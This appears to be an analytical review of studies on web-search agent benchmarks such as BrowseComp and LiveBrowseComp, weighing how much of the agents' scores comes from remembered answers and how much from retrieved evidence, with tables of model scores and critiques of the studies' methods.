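In the first, six models worked without tools on questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. Their pass@4 scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with a mean of 38.9%. On BrowseComp, memory and search combined differently in two of the models. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores.

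| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4 | 62% |

With tools, the two models score about three points apart. DeepSeek gains much more mainly because it started lower, as the gain formula predicts. DeepSeek answered the closed-book questions with its reasoning mode off, while the researchers did not control MiniMax's. Models recall more facts when they reason first, so DeepSeek's closed-book score of 20.4% may understate what it knows.

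The high closed-book scores may not come entirely from general knowledge. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data, so some models may have seen the questions themselves.

Models also vary greatly in how much they know. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) gave BrowseComp-Plus questions to 12 mostly small systems without search, and the scores were almost always close to zero. *DeepStress* concludes that models can't answer these questions without documents, but the larger models tested in *LiveBrowseComp* got 20% to 44% of questions right in at least one of four attempts.

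For the second test, the researchers removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. The agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant documents and hard negatives. The table gives pass@4 scores.

| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
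| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Mean | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this crippled search than with no search at all.

The third test traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document, and the share rose above 60% late in the search. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models mentioned it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

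### Why blocked searches fail

*LiveBrowseComp* takes the second result as a sign that agents use search as a "confirmation channel" for their own guesses. But an agent that relied on memory would have kept its remembered answer when the search found nothing and scored near the closed-book level. Instead, the mean fell by 20 points. An agent that trusts documents over memory, as users want in most situations, would fail this way because the remaining documents include hard negatives that can lead it to a wrong answer.

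Differences between the prompts may also have contributed. The closed-book prompt tells the model to make its best guess and commit to it, while the default search prompt asks for a rigorous investigation that cross-checks sources and notes uncertainty. With the search prompt, some models may still have considered the right answer but not given it without support. The published scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how often this happened.

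Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, took BrowseComp-Plus questions that four models had answered wrongly from memory and gave the models documents on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. Google's Gemma-4-31B declined to answer 57.8% of the time, Qwen3.5-35B 41.8%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 31.9%, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano less than 1%. With no documents, Gemma had declined only 8.5% of the time and Qwen 2.0%.

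Rousseau and colleagues found similar differences when they replaced the search tool with a program that generated documents to specification. When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1, a small model trained to search, answered wrongly 79.2% of the time, up from 19.5% with good documents. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano mostly declined to answer or kept searching until they ran out of tool calls. A low score with the evidence removed can therefore mean either that a model was misled or that it was sensibly cautious.

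### Guessing as part of searching

The third test depends on what counts as a query from the model's own reasoning. BrowseComp questions describe things without naming them, so anyone writing a useful query has to supply some names. A model may also read two documents and infer a name that appears in neither. The test would count a search for that name as the model's own idea, although the model inferred it from retrieved evidence.

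Competent people search this way too. When someone who knows a lot about films is asked to identify one from a vague description, they think of a likely title, look it up and drop it if the plot doesn't match. Their knowledge saves them from checking hundreds of films. A benchmark that treats that knowledge as contamination leaves out part of what makes them good at the task.

*AgentIR* (2026) presents a search system that passes the agent's reasoning to the search engine along with the query, because the reasoning often includes a guess about what the agent will find. In one example, a conventional search engine given only the query wrongly treated it as a search for video-game studios. The guesses draw on both the agent's memory and what it has already read.

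An agent risks keeping to its first guess. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured two habits in agents' searches on BrowseComp: the share of queries that investigate a specific candidate, and how often the agent switches to a different line of search. Agents that did both often were the most successful. The success rate was 25% for agents that investigated specific candidates but seldom switched, and 26% for those that switched often but seldom had a specific candidate. These are correlations, and easier questions may make both habits easier, but they fit the view that guesses help when an agent is willing to abandon them.

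Zhou and colleagues then built a system that proposes up to five hypotheses, investigates each in a separate search and compares the evidence before answering. On a small subset of BrowseComp, it raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% with one ordinary search to 60.0%. Most of this gain came from searching several times, since running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer gave 58.3%. Judging by the scores, the subset probably had 60 questions, so 58.3% and 60.0% would differ by one question. However, the new system needed about 29% fewer tool calls than five ordinary searches combined by a majority vote.

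### LiveBrowseComp's questions about the last 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions to test agents on facts they couldn't remember. The questions start from six constantly updated sources on news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. Each must depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the set was built.

A second filter removed well-known events. For example, a film scored higher for obscurity if it had few votes on a film website and no box-office revenue. The filters kept about 1,000 of about 459,000 news articles. One sample question describes a film about diaspora made by two production companies, one named after a budgeting method of the 1970s. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film from March 2026.

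Other people then checked that the evidence for each question led to only one answer, and looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. They dropped a question if older pages were enough to answer it, or if any of three people could solve it within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The next table shows avg@4 scores with search.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
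|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
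| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

*LiveBrowseComp* gives the range of the drops as 25 to 40 points, but its scores imply a range of 14 to 36.

The models also ranked in a different order on the new questions. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new set, where 1 would mean the same order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH. It concludes that rankings on older questions partly reflect how much a model knows. This conclusion depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek v3.2. The scores in the table give a correlation of 0.77 between BrowseComp and the new set. Without DeepSeek v3.2, that correlation rises to 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.86 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH.

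DeepSeek v3.2's small drop may not reflect an unusual ability to find new facts. On EvoBrowseComp, a later benchmark about new facts, it scored 28 points lower than on BrowseComp, while GLM-5 scored 23 points lower.

### How much of the drop comes from memory

The gain formula allows a rough check on *LiveBrowseComp*'s explanation. If search never loses a remembered answer (r₁ = 1) and k is the closed-book pass@4 score, MiniMax's 60.4% on BrowseComp implies that it found the answers to (60.4 − 44.5)/55.5, or 29%, of the questions it didn't remember. It scored 28.0% on LiveBrowseComp, so remembered answers could explain its entire drop.

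Remembered answers explain less of the drop for other models. The same calculation gives 52% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 50% for Kimi-K2.6 (using Kimi's closed-book score from BrowseComp-Plus), but they scored 38.3% and 31.7% on the new questions. Remembered answers therefore account for less than half of either drop, even though both assumptions favor a larger role for memory. DeepSeek's share might be larger if it had been allowed to reason in the closed-book test. The rest of each drop may come from half-remembered facts that guide a search without supplying the answer, or from other differences between the two sets.

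To test whether the new questions were simply harder, the researchers asked a separate group of people to solve questions from both sets using only web search, spending at least two hours before giving up. The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. This is good evidence that people can find the necessary pages and that the new clues are not much harder to follow.

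The human results are less informative about the agents' tools. All the agents used the same commercial search service, which returned up to ten results per query. That service may cover recent or obscure pages less well than the search engines people used. People may also have found it easier to use a website's own filters, for example to list software vulnerabilities by date. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that a different search index could change the results.

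The human results also cannot separate the effects of recency and obscurity on a model's memory, because the researchers required the same questions to be both recent and obscure. A model might not know about an eight-minute film even if it came out in 2016. A better design would compare old facts with new ones that are equally famous or equally obscure.

EvoBrowseComp comes a little closer to separating the effects of newness and obscurity. Its 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, need facts from 2026. Wang and colleagues filtered out popular older facts but did not require the new ones to be obscure. Without tools, most models scored below 5%. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 9.0% in English and 14.0% in Chinese, though its cutoff falls a month into the period. The best closed-book scores described earlier for LiveNewsBench, which draws on prominent news, were higher. The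 three sets differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that models struggle to answer questions about new facts from memory even when the facts are not obscure, and that obscurity lowers scores further.

Even on LiveBrowseComp, memory can help during the search, because only one clue in a question has to be recent. One question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026, then asks when a similar flaw appeared in an email marketing tool. The answer is 2020, and a model might remember the older flaw once it knows what type to look for. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore goes too far in attributing the remaining differences between models to search strategy alone.

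### Newer scores

Later models have improved on both sets without closing the gap. The model card for XYZAILab's *XYZ-Aquila-pro*, a search agent trained from one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, gives the following scores.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XYZ-Aquila-pro | 84.8% | 53.7% | 31.1 |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 83.7% | 50.4% | 33.3 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 78.8% | 48.7% | 30.1 |
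| Nex-N2-mini | 74.1% | 41.4% | 32.7 |
| Agents-A1 | 75.5% | 29.6% | 45.9 |

Agents-A1 and Nex-N2-mini score almost the same on BrowseComp but 12 points apart on LiveBrowseComp, which supports the claim that BrowseComp scores can be poor predictors of LiveBrowseComp scores. Part of that gap could come from the software around the models, since XYZAILab itself ran both models on LiveBrowseComp but took their BrowseComp scores from public reports. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) lists a score of 51.39 for an XYZ system with different software and fewer than 40 billion parameters, compared with 48.7 for XYZ-Aquila-mini.

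The closed-book result of less than 2% on LiveBrowseComp applies only to the models tested in spring 2026. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may have learned the benchmark's recent facts in training.

### Telling a good test from mere confirmation

An agent that tests its guesses well keeps the right ones and drops the wrong ones, while one that just confirms them keeps both. Researchers can compare these behaviours by giving an agent a right or wrong guess and letting it search.

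Pagadala and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5 and Nemotron on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Before the agent searched, they added a tentative answer to the conversation, such as "My best guess without searching is" followed by a name. The wrong guesses were usually ones the model itself had given without search. The table shows how often the agent gave each answer, first without a guess and then with one.

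| Agent | Right answer, without → with a right guess | Wrong answer, without → with a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 29% → 46% | 2% → 10% |
| Nemotron | 13% → 34% | 3% → 21% |

Being given a right guess raised Nemotron's chance of giving that answer by 21 percentage points, and being given a wrong one raised it by 18, so searching did little to help it tell right guesses from wrong ones. Qwen did better, with increases of 17 points for right guesses and 8 for wrong ones. Neither agent simply confirmed what it was given. Even with the right answer in the conversation, both gave it less than half the time, partly because runs that ended without a properly marked answer counted as failures. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

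The evidence an agent reads strongly affects its answers. In another experiment, the models couldn't search but received passages containing the right answer. When the conversation also included their own wrong answer, stated confidently, accuracy fell by 16.1 points for Nemotron but by no more than two points for Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen. Three of the four models could therefore drop a wrong answer when given passages containing the right one.

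When Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the answer at the top of the first search results, agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with inserting a passage that didn't settle the question. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron still kept searching until it reached its limit, and then gave no answer. *LiveBrowseComp*'s finding that agents seldom use the evidence they retrieve may therefore partly reflect pages they never opened rather than a preference for memory.

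The evidence-blocking test could separate these explanations with a few changes. Researchers could use the same instructions with and without search, and record whether the agent declines, keeps its remembered answer or adopts a wrong one from the documents. They could also compare a search over a collection that includes hard negatives with a search that returns nothing. An agent that stops giving its remembered answers only when hard negatives are present has been misled, while one that also stops when the search returns nothing is unwilling to answer without confirmation.

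Another approach is to make memory and documents disagree. Rousseau and colleagues had their program write false documents for every search. GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning, still answered 60% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, an older benchmark whose facts many models know. Accuracy fell almost to zero on BrowseComp-Plus, where the systems they tested could recall little of the relevant information. This test rewards relying on memory, so it needs a counterpart in which the documents are right and the memory is out of date. An agent could do well on both only by judging the sources.

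Researchers who want to measure only the evidence an agent collects can have a different model write the final answer. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B because it answers fewer questions correctly from memory than the alternative, a DeepSeek model. Without documents, Qwen got 18.6% of the 3,869 test questions exactly right and DeepSeek got 36.7%. Using Qwen reduces the number of answers that come from memory but doesn't eliminate them, and the searching agent can still use its own memory to choose what to look for.
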